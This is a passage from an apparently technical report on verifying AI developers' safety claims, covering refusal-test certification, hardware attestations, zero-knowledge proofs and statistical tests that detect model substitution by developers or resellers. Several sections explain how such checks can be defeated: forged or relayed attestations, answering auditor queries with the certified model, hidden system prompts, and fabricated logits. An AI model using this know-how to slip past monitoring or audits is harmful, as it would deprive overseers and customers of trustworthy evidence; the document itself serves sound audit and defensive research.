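The test itself can also change. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per FrontierMath problem and re-ran only a selection of recent, high-scoring models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a larger change in June 2026, when the institute addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across models while their ranking stayed similar. A certificate that ranked one model above another would probably still be correct after this change, but one that gave a percentage score would not.

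Developers may change a system prompt or a filter every few weeks, and a full re-run each time would be expensive. The auditor could instead send 400 fresh requests every month. Under the 19-failure rule, a model with a true pass rate of 97% would have a 35% chance of failing the test at least once in a year, which is too high. Raising the limit to 22 failures cuts this to 6%. A 95% model would then fail the test in only about a third of months, but it would almost certainly fail at least once in a year. If the developer has changed nothing between tests, the auditor can also combine the monthly results. Three months give 1,200 requests, enough to detect the difference between 97% and 95% more than 95% of the time.

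## Reading and comparing attestations

Re-running the test every month can detect a change in the refusal rate, but it takes hundreds of requests and does not show what the developer changed. If the developer runs both the test and the public service in enclaves, the auditor can instead compare the two signed attestations, without sending the model any harmful requests.

An enclave would also have prevented the original falsehood if the test program had scored the replies inside it. The developer could not have rewritten 40 replies between the model and the scorer, so the signed result would have been 1,900 refusals.

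### What an attestation contains

| Field | In the refusal test | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The weights and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) | Attach the result to another model |
| Code hash | The program that sends requests and scores replies | Loosen the scoring rule |
| Dataset hash | The 2,000 requests | Use easier requests |
| Settings hash | System prompt, filters, sampling | Add an instruction to refuse |
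| Environment measurement | Firmware, operating system and enclave program at launch | Run a program that reports false hashes |
| Result | 1,900 of 2,000 | Change the number afterwards |
| Nonce | A random number that the auditor chose | Present an old attestation as new |
| Time | The date of publication | Leave it unclear which period the result covers |
| Signature | Made with a key that only the chip holds | Invent all of the above |

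The chip itself fills in only some of these fields. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the roughly one-kilobyte report that AMD's server chips produce. The chip enters the hash of the software loaded at launch as the environment measurement and signs the report. The program inside the enclave can add only 64 bytes of its own, enough for two ordinary hashes, so it lists the other fields in a separate file, called a *manifest*, and puts the manifest's hash in those 64 bytes. The auditor can believe the model hash and the result only because the chip has identified the program that recorded them.

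*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) specifies that a signed evaluation should cover hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the score, plus a separate attestation from the graphics chip. Its list for evaluation omits the settings entry that it includes for training. In a refusal test, the system prompt can matter as much as the weights, so the auditor should insist on a settings entry or check that the measured code fixes the settings.

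AMD's report has no date. Because it includes the nonce, the enclave must have made it after the auditor chose that number. If the report is published in a *transparency log*, a public list where people can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed, the publication date is the latest date the enclave could have made it.

### Verification, in order

On AMD's hardware, the auditor would proceed as follows:

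1. **Signature chain.** The auditor checks that the chip's key signed the report, that an AMD intermediate key signed the certificate for the chip's key, and that AMD's root key signed the certificate for the intermediate one. It compares the root key with a copy it already holds, because someone who controls the network could send a fake.
2. **Revocation.** It looks for the certificates on AMD's list of revoked ones. It also rejects reports from firmware older than a set minimum, since old versions may have known flaws.
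3. **Freshness.** It looks for its own nonce.
4. **Reference values.** It compares the environment measurement with the approved hash, and checks that debugging mode, which production systems should never use, is off.
5. **Binding.** It hashes the manifest, compares the hash with the one in the signed report, and reads the model hash and the result from that same manifest.

The manifest must include the nonce, unless the program puts the nonce in the 64 bytes itself. A customer who reads the certificate a year later cannot choose a nonce. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' protocol, the party that requested the test supplies the nonce and passes the evidence on, so later readers must trust that party or the log for the date.

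Producing the reference values takes the most work. To predict the environment measurement, somebody has to rebuild the software byte for byte from its source code, and even a timestamp left in one file changes the hash. AMD reduces this work by letting the software's owner sign the expected measurement in advance. The chip then blocks any launch that does not match, and the report identifies the owner's key. The auditor can keep a short list of trusted signers instead of a long list of hashes, but it then relies on the signers to approve only sound software.

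Somebody also has to decide what to approve. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the reference values to the authority that releases the model's decryption keys. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites a Microsoft service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, runtime software and system prompt. A developer under audit should not be the only one to approve the program that tests it. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations can inspect code together and then run it on their private data. The same procedure would suit the refusal test. The auditor and the developer would both read the code and then approve its hash.

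### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs a whole benchmark inside an enclave, whereas AFTUNE uses an enclave only to replay sampled blocks. In each of the system's three protocols, the enclave first starts from a public software image, creates a pair of encryption keys, and attests to the image and the public key. Anyone who verifies this attestation can then encrypt data that only this enclave can read.

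The first protocol, PREPARE, is optional. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, which *quantises* it (stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory). The enclave hashes both versions, returns the smaller one to the developer encrypted, and signs a record linking the two hashes, which it publishes in a transparency log.

In ATTESTABLEAUDIT, the developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code from either party cannot interfere with the measurements. It then releases a single overall result with an attestation that ties the result to the model and the test. In the published pseudocode, the signature covers only the hashes of the model and the test, but according to the accompanying text it also covers the result. The omission is probably a mistake, but if someone copied the pseudocode,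 the result could be altered without invalidating the signature.

INFERENCE serves the audited model to users. The enclave first downloads the earlier attestations. The developer then loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited model's hash. Each user gets a reply with an attestation that links the model, its audit result, the user's prompt and the reply. A user who receives harmful help can later show a regulator that an audited model produced it.

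Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts each from the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (provocative user messages). They repeated the tests on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a graphics chip (GPU) with the 16-bit model.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
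|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| 8 cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The reported cost of an attestable audit is 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the published prices give that ratio for four processor cores without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave then roughly doubles the cost because Amazon's system needs a larger machine.

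The cost is still small. If replies average 250 tokens, the 2,000-request refusal test would cost about $29 in this enclave and 60 cents on the GPU. Time is the greater obstacle, since the test would take about three days in the enclave and about 41 minutes on the GPU.

The system does not by itself prevent selective reporting. The machine's operator can stop an enclave before it publishes a bad result, and Schnabl and colleagues leave such interruptions out of their threat model. One useful safeguard is that the auditor can count the runs, because it must upload its requests again for each one.

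### GPU enclaves and newer systems

Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave spanning a GPU would reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Such hardware was already on sale, and Chantasantitam and colleagues have since paired an Intel processor that supports enclaves with an NVIDIA H100. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted connection, and each produces its own attestation, so the verifier must check two signature chains.

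On this system, Llama-3.1-8B completed all 57 subjects of the MMLU test in 7.9 minutes, and hashing and signing took 2.5% of that time. Across three models, the share was 0.9% to 2.5% when the enclave held the test questions in memory and 7.7% to 11.2% when the questions stayed on disk. It was higher on disk because the operator could alter the questions there during the test, so the program had to hash each one as it read it. This hashing took about 2.3 milliseconds per question, or under five seconds for the 2,000 requests of the refusal test.

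These percentages leave out the overhead of the enclave itself, since Chantasantitam and colleagues compared their system with the same enclave without the hashing and signing. They cannot be compared with the figure of 21.7 or 48 for the earlier prototype. The design also assumes that the model fits on one GPU. Theirs has 94 GB of memory, enough for at most 47 billion weights at two bytes each. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that the largest models do not fit in a single enclave, but adds that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have commercial reasons to solve such problems because they already sell or plan such private AI services.

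*Cove*, a framework presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is meant to make audits easier to set up. Earlier systems used a custom protocol for each kind of audit, so the parties had to establish trust again whenever the model, the code or the participants changed. *Cove* provides reusable attested steps that the parties can combine into longer workflows. Its open-source version runs on Intel hardware. The paper demonstrates a confidential benchmark from start to finish and describes how to express more complex audits, including one in which two parties verify each other's capabilities.

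### Comparing two attestations

The auditor first verifies each attestation separately and then compares them field by field. The fields that should match depend on the purpose.

| Field | Tested model and deployed model | Same model at two dates | Two auditors or hardware makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Same, or linked by a conversion record | Same | Same |
| System prompt, filters, settings | Same | Same | Same |
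| Test code and requests | Only in the test's attestation | Same if the test was repeated exactly | Same for a replication, different for an independent test |
| Environment measurement | Different programs, so different | May change with updates | Different |
| Nonce, time, signature | Different | Different | Different |

**Tested model and deployed model.** When the environment measurements differ for good reason, as they do here, the auditor checks each against its own reference value. The service should hash the weights once, when it loads them. When Chantasantitam and colleagues' program hashed them for a single question, the time to answer rose from 14.5 seconds to 43.3. When it hashed them once for a session of 50 questions, hashing and signing took only 11% of the time.

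The auditor also has to check that the attestation comes from the machine that answers customers. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection and found that none stopped relay attacks, in which a client verifies a genuine enclave but sends its data to a different machine. The flaw affected real products, including the system that processes WhatsApp users' AI requests.

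Even without such an attack, an attestation covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the operator can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware with a different model. If a developer serves customers from 500 machines, a matching attestation from one of them is weak evidence about the other 499, unless customers' software refuses to connect to any machine that lacks a matching attestation.

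When an auditor compares two attestations of the same model made a year apart, the firmware version and environment measurement should differ, because the developer should have installed security updates. The auditor should worry more if they are the same. The model hash and settings should not have changed, and if they have, the certificate has lapsed. The auditor should archive each attestation with the reference values and revocation list from its date, which are needed for the comparison and for any re-examination after an incident.

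**Two auditors or hardware makers.** AMD and Intel measure the launch in different formats, so only the hashes in the manifests can be compared, and only if both programs computed them the same way. For data on disk, Chantasantitam and colleagues use a program whose hash does not depend on the order in which it reads the records. The same 2,000 requests would therefore hash differently in an audit that kept them in memory and one that read them from disk. A further attestation, which takes under four milliseconds per record to produce, can link both hashes to the same data. Gloria Z warns that, conversely, two different models can share a hash if the hashing scheme is badly specified, for instance if it does not fix the order of the weights.

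If both auditors use the same requests and settings, their results should agree apart from rounding and any randomness in the replies. If each uses its own secret requests, the results come from two separate samples, so the auditors have to compare them statistically, as they would with a certification re-run.

### A worked example: the same model in fewer bits

Suppose an enclave tested the refusal model at 16 bits per weight, and the developer then quantised it to 4 bits to make it cheaper to serve. The model hash is 7c1e… in the test's attestation and e04b… in the service's, so the comparison fails. The auditor cannot tell from the hashes whether the developer altered a single weight or swapped in another company's model.

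The developer now produces a conversion record, made by an enclave that did the quantising.

| Attestation | Model going in | Model coming out | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 7c1e… | None | 1,900 refusals in 2,000 |
| Conversion | 7c1e… | e04b… | 16 bits to 4 bits, hash of the settings |
| Service | e04b… | None | System prompt, filters |

The auditor checks the record's signature, revocation status and freshness, as with any attestation. The auditor then confirms that the environment measurement belongs to a program that only quantises, since a program that also fine-tuned the model could produce a record with the same two hashes. If everything matches, the served model is a quantised copy of the tested one. Chantasantitam and colleagues made such a record for Llama-3.1-8B in 13.5 minutes, including 39 seconds for hashing and signing.

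The mismatch now has an innocent explanation, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the 4-bit model refuses 95% of harmful requests. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit one on the GPU. On ToxicChat it gave 12 toxic replies in 500, against 13 for the 16-bit model. If the two runs are treated as independent, that difference has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a change as large as the gap between 97% and 95%.

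It would be better to quantise first and test the version that customers will use. Schnabl and colleagues follow this order when the developer serves the quantised model, but they also let a developer test the quantised version and serve the full one, arguing that the audit is a valid approximation. A signature cannot prove that the approximation is valid. If the developer has already tested the 16-bit model, the auditor can accept the conversion record and send a fresh set of requests to the 4-bit model.

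### Attestations backed by proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can do the same job without an enclave. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a complete evaluation this way. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The paper's software converts a model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each input showing that a model with a given weights hash produced the stated output.

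Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all contain the same weights hash, and work out the score. These proofs reveal every output, so South and colleagues also describe a final proof that combines them and discloses only the score. Once the model is in service, a customer who doubts a reply can demand a proof for it. If the weights hash in that proof matches the one from the evaluation, the tested model can produce that reply. The developer can send replies immediately and produce proofs later, only for those that somebody questions.

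Making proofs took too much time and storage for this to work with any useful language model. The largest language model tested, a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, needed 2,781 seconds per proof and a 219 GB key for making proofs. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

Proving has since become much faster. Lim and Yong's full proof for TinyLlama, which has 4,400 times as many parameters, took 21 minutes. But at zkLLM's speed, proving 2,000 replies of 250 tokens each from a 13-billion-parameter model would take one machine nearly 13 years. For now, a developer could realistically use proofs only to answer an occasional challenge about a small model.

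### What ran, and whether it was any good

An enclave will sign a test's result even if the test is bad, for example because it contains only easy requests.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the developer of an AI agent prove that a public safety filter, or guardrail, ran before the agent replied. The enclave's measurement covers the filter, and the signed data include a hash of the user's message and the reply. The agent itself stays private. Verification failed in all 210 trials in which the researchers altered the filter's code, the attestation or the reply. The system increased response times by 34% on average, and users could check an attestation in 5 milliseconds.

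However, Llama Guard 3, the content filter Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their tests. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter, find ways around it, and still present valid proofs. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. An auditor could still use a proof of guardrail to confirm, without repeating the test, that the public service is running the filter named in a refusal certificate.

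### Changes after launch

The chip measures the software when the enclave starts. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in that software, the measurement stays the same. The measurement also excludes files that the program reads from disk or downloads after launch, unless the program hashes them itself.

Gloria Z considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which emphasised the same problem. A program's behaviour often depends on options that the operator sets when starting it. If the program in the refusal test takes its system prompt from an option that the measurement doesn't cover, the developer could add "refuse anything doubtful" for the test and remove it for customers. Both environment measurements would still match what the auditor expected.

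The remedy is to put the whole configuration in a file, include the file's hash in the launch measurement, and have the first program that runs enforce the configuration. Gloria Z describes a company, Tinfoil, that does this. The auditor has to read the source code to confirm that no other option can change the replies. This is slow but only needs to be done once per version.

### Trust in the hardware maker

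Everything in an attestation depends on the secrecy of the chip's key. Anyone who obtains such a key, or can get the maker to certify a false one, can sign an attestation for a test that never took place. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders could forge attestations or otherwise defeat the protection:

- Intel (2025) acknowledged new attacks on its enclaves by people with physical access to the server, and repeated that it does not count such attacks among those its technology is meant to stop.
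- Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that used only software to extract the secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD chips. An attacker could then forge reports for any firmware version, so a minimum-version rule would not catch them. The first flaw in the chain now has a fix.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026), published in September, showed that whoever controls an AMD server's software could forge valid attestations without touching the hardware.
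- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, showed in the same month that someone with physical access could forge attestations on Intel's current system.

Chipmakers designed enclaves mainly for customers who rent cloud computers and want to prevent the operator from accessing their data. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's guarantees assume that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically. This is reasonable for a large cloud company with many customers. But in an audit, the developer is the party under suspicion, and if it owns the server, it has all the access these attacks require.

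The refusal test should therefore run on a machine with current firmware that the developer neither owns nor operates. This is easy to arrange for a test lasting a few hours, but much harder for the public service, which may run on thousands of machines in the developer's own buildings. The attestation from the service therefore deserves less trust than the one from the test.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. A developer that wanted to falsify the result would then have to defeat each maker's system. But this also puts the weights and the secret requests at greater risk, because a weakness in any one of the enclaves could expose them. An auditor with only 2,000 requests to protect may accept that risk more readily than a developer that has to protect its weights.

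## Testing whether the served model is the one that was measured

Suppose the developer withdraws the 97% figure and correctly reports that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests. If it secretly sends a tenth of its customers' requests to a cheaper model that refuses only 75%, customers get a refusal rate of 93%, even though every record of the test is true. This is usually called *model substitution*. Comparing the hashes of the tested and deployed models would expose it, but only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves. Otherwise the auditor has to rely on the service's responses.

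Most of the evidence that substitution happens comes from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested three of the resellers on 24 endpoints, each being one model at one seller. On 11 of the 24, the replies looked more like those of another model than those of the model advertised. Two sellers offered a "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through the resellers, so anyone who tested it through a reseller would have thought it safer than it was. Unregistered resellers have less reputation to lose than a large developer, so these figures are weak evidence of how often developers substitute models.

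*The name is not the model*, a forum post from June 2026, comes closer to the refusal test. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro by two routes in the same week. A panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model gave harmful help on 57% of the requests by one route and 12% by the other. In a later test, two routes reported the same dated version and still differed widely. On one of the original routes, the share of requests the model accepted, by a cruder measure, fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days. These results come from one author testing one model with one reply per request, so they show how large such a gap can be but not how common it is. The author doesn't claim that the weights differed and thinks a hidden system prompt or policy is more likely, in which case comparing the weights alone would have shown no difference.

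### The hypothesis test

A language model gives each possible reply to a request some probability. Let P be the distribution of replies from the system that was measured and Q the distribution from the system that customers reach. The auditor starts from the hypothesis that P = Q, collects replies, and rejects the hypothesis if those replies would be very unlikely under it. The test's false-alarm rate is the chance of rejecting the hypothesis when the two systems are the same, and its *power* is the chance of rejecting it when they differ.

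Repeating the refusal test is a crude way to check whether the served model is the one that was measured, because it reduces each reply to "refused" or "complied". Two models that refuse equally often usually differ in the wording of their replies, so a test that uses the whole reply can detect a difference with far fewer requests. Those requests also don't need to be harmful.

Some simpler methods work badly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that asking a model its name does not reveal a change of size, version or numerical precision. A compressed copy will normally give the same name as the original. Programs trained to recognise a model from its style need a great many replies, and the same earlier work found that they also fail to detect compressed copies. Different models can also happen to get similar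 benchmark scores. One of the resellers studied by Zhang and colleagues apparently sold Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini, and these two models score 42.9% and 44.6% on GPQA. They are easier to tell apart on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics test, where they score 3.3% and 14.4%.

### Comparing replies with a trusted copy

If the auditor, or a delegate, can run the claimed model, it can generate its own replies and compare them with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It needs a measure k of how similar two replies are, for which they count the positions where both have the same token. For one request, with y and y′ drawn from the copy and z and z′ from the service,

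MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

Suppose the copy replies "I cannot help" and "I cannot assist", and the service replies "I can help" and "I can assist". The two replies from each source match in two positions. The four mixed pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, whereas replies from a single distribution would give about zero on average. Four replies are too few to support a conclusion. To test whether an MMD is surprisingly high, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give an MMD at least as high.

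With 25 requests and ten replies per request from each side, the test had a median power of 77% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker against small changes. A version that compares letters instead of tokens always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, but it detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would reject the genuine model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at under $1 per endpoint, and it flagged 11.

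A provider can easily notice the same question being asked ten times and answer it from the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues' test therefore sends each request once, using requests that look like ordinary traffic. The auditor generates many replies to the same request on its own copy of the model. It scores these replies and the service's reply by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens their tokens typically appear, then ranks the service's reply among its own. If the models are the same, that rank is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest. Over many requests, a cluster of ranks at one end indicates a different model. With the same number of queries, this test had more power than MMD in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried, including when the provider used a different model for only some requests.

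Both tests assume that the auditor knows exactly how an honest provider would run the model. But honest providers use different randomness settings and repetition penalties and add default system prompts, often without documenting these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated both tests to tolerate 16 to 18 such set-ups. The recalibrated tests had zero power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

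Mei and colleagues' own method relies on the fact that an honest change of settings affects all the replies a little, while partial substitution adds a few very odd ones. It has three steps:

1. The auditor runs its copy over each reply and measures how surprising the reply is, compared with what the copy would expect of its own replies. The score z is the excess surprise divided by its standard deviation. A reply with a surprise of 43, where the copy expects 31 with a standard deviation of 3, has z = 4.
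2. It finds the single randomness setting at which the scores of the whole batch average out to about zero. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings.
3. It counts the replies that still have z above 3. If there are more than the honest set-ups would produce, which in these tests meant more than five to eight in 200, it flags the endpoint.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest commercial endpoints. The table shows how often a 200-request audit detected 10% substitution for one claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B.

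| Model behind a tenth of the replies | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The same previous release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the chance of detection on the longer replies was only 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies substituted. This is a serious weakness for the refusal test, because a developer that wants a more permissive model would probably fine-tune the one it certified, and the result might resemble the original more closely than the previous release does.

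When an endpoint added its own system prompt, the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones. This is a false alarm for someone who cares only about the weights, but the refusal test's auditor would want to know about the added prompt. That auditor should calibrate the method using only the system prompt and settings named in the certificate.

### Using token probabilities

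Some services return, with each token, the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. These probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test whether a service has changed since an earlier date, without needing a copy of the model.

The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the candidate tokens. Rounding and other customers' traffic make these fluctuate slightly, so the auditor repeats the request about ten times and averages the values for each token. Later, the auditor repeats the whole procedure and compares the averages. If the token "It" had an average log probability of −1.20 during the certification test, varying by about 0.02, and has −1.35 now, something has changed. A shuffling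 test like the one for MMD shows how unlikely such a difference would be by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this test on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. Its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.67 for MMD, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less, was hard to detect with any of the tests. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for MMD.

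They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly, for over four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Nobody outside the providers knows what these changes were. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics driver, so an alarm should lead to a closer examination, such as a certification re-run, before any accusation.

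A provider can also withdraw this kind of access. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned token probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests for changes using the first token of each reply, without needing its probability.

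The auditor has to record the baseline for later comparisons from the system that is taking the certification test, preferably during the test itself. If the auditor records it from the public service a week later, the developer may already have switched models, and the comparisons will show no change.

### Closed models with text only

When the weights are secret and a service returns only text, an auditor can still compare a reseller with the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) does this by asking about facts obscure enough that models differ in which ones they recall. In a test with 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what fraction of a reseller's traffic another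 model answers.

An alternative is fingerprinting, in which the tester sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. To measure error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up three endpoints that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, while MMD wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. The substituting endpoints swapped the model every time, which is easier to detect than occasional substitution.

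A matching fingerprint is weak evidence that the service is the same. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

None of these methods helps much if the developer is the suspect, because the official service used for comparison is then in doubt.

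### A switch made for the audit

*Trust from afar*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests how many queries a verifier needs to distinguish altered copies of GPT-2 from a trusted original. The verifier sends challenges and compares the responses with those it expects. The kind of challenge mattered more than the kind of alteration. One cheating responder switched between models and passed every test made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A model with a backdoor passed every ordinary kind of query, but one query designed around the trigger revealed it. These results are encouraging only if the verifier has some idea of what to look for. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so the number of queries may not carry over to larger models.

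The study also notes that no statistical test alone can rule out that the developer switches models for the audit. If the developer recognises every request from the auditor and answers it with the certified model, the replies the auditor receives have exactly the distribution P. A test that passes an honest developer 95% of the time will then pass this one 95% of the time too, however many requests the auditor sends. As a remedy, the study proposes a zero-knowledge proof that ties each response to a model the developer has already committed to.

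Without such a proof, the auditor's only defence is to be hard to recognise. The tests by Zhu et al. and Mei et al. make this easier because they send each request only once and can use the kinds of requests real customers make. An auditor who sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, as is one who sends 400 harmful requests from a new account. An auditor who has to send that many harmful requests should spread them over many accounts and several weeks, and mix them with ordinary requests.

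A developer may also send every suspicious-looking request to a more cautious model, whoever sends it. If customers' harmful requests go there too, the auditor measures the refusal rate customers get, without anyone being misled. The auditor should worry about anything that could distinguish its requests from those of customers, such as its account, payment details, network address, or wording taken from a published test.

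### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines disguised queries with commitments, which make the provider fix the evidence about each reply before it learns whether an auditor sent the query.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the claimed model at full numerical precision.
2. For every request from anybody, it records the model's *logits*, the scores from which the program chooses each token. It returns a commitment to them with the reply.
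3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving a reply, it immediately reveals who it is and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same reply, forcing it to follow the tokens already chosen, and measures at each token how far the recorded logits are from the recomputed ones.
5. It proves that it did this correctly and that the reply follows from the recorded logits. The auditor learns the distribution of the distances, but not the logits or the weights.
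6. The auditor flags the reply if too large a share of its tokens have a large distance.

The fourth step avoids a problem with replays, in which one rounding difference changes a token and everything after it. The distance is how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn one set of predictions into the other. When Guo and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B honestly in a 16-bit format, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens. The share was 1.7% in an 8-bit format and 11% when they substituted the 8-billion-parameter model.

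Because the auditor can repeat the check many times, each one may be quite insensitive. Guo and colleagues give the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, where the check catches only 1% of the altered replies and never flags an honest one. Each query then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider, and the number of queries needed for a 95% chance is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

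In the experiments, the check detected 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from 8-bit models and 42% to 99% of replies from smaller substitutes. At a 42% detection rate, 70 queries would be enough.

The figure of 3,000 applies only if a single flag is enough to accuse the provider. Guo and colleagues estimate that the check flags fewer than one honest reply in 100,000, but at that rate an auditor sending 3,000 queries a day would falsely accuse an honest provider on up to 3% of days. They therefore allow three flags a day before accusing the provider. This makes a false accusation extremely unlikely, but it cuts the chance of catching the provider in the example to about 35% on any one day. Over a month, the chance of never catching it is about one in half a million. Guo and colleagues extrapolated the false-alarm rate from a few thousand honest replies, none of which the check flagged.

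For an honest provider, recording the logits and committing to them reduced the number of tokens served per second by 0.3% to 1%. But the prototype makes its proofs in an enclave on an ordinary processor, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the reply on graphics chips. If a reply takes ten seconds, its proof takes more than an hour, and 3,000 proofs a day would need about 140 such machines. A company that answers billions of requests a day could easily run that many, but a small developer might not be able to.

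IMMACULATE's guarantee depends on the assumption that the provider cheats to save money. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude a provider that spends extra computation to serve a different model. Their argument that fabricated logits bring no advantage depends on the same assumption. Fabricating logits close to those of the claimed model would take about as much work as running that model, so a provider trying to save money would have no reason to do it.

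The assumption fits a reseller better than it fits the developer in the refusal test, which may want to serve a more permissive model because customers like it. Such a developer could afford to run both models, answer from the permissive one, and use the certified one to work out plausible logits, altering them wherever the two models choose different tokens. Whether a reply refuses or helps can depend on its first few words, and altering the logits for a handful of tokens in a reply of several hundred might stay below the threshold. Guo and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. The auditor also reveals itself each time it demands a proof, so it needs a steady supply of new accounts.

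### Choosing a test by access

| What the auditor can get | Test | What the result can show | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Comparison with earlier replies, or with the official service, as in *KBF* | The service has changed, or a reseller's model differs from the developer's | A bad baseline, or a dishonest official service |
| Token probabilities | Chauvin and colleagues' one-token test | Even a small change since the baseline | The provider recognises the query or stops returning probabilities |
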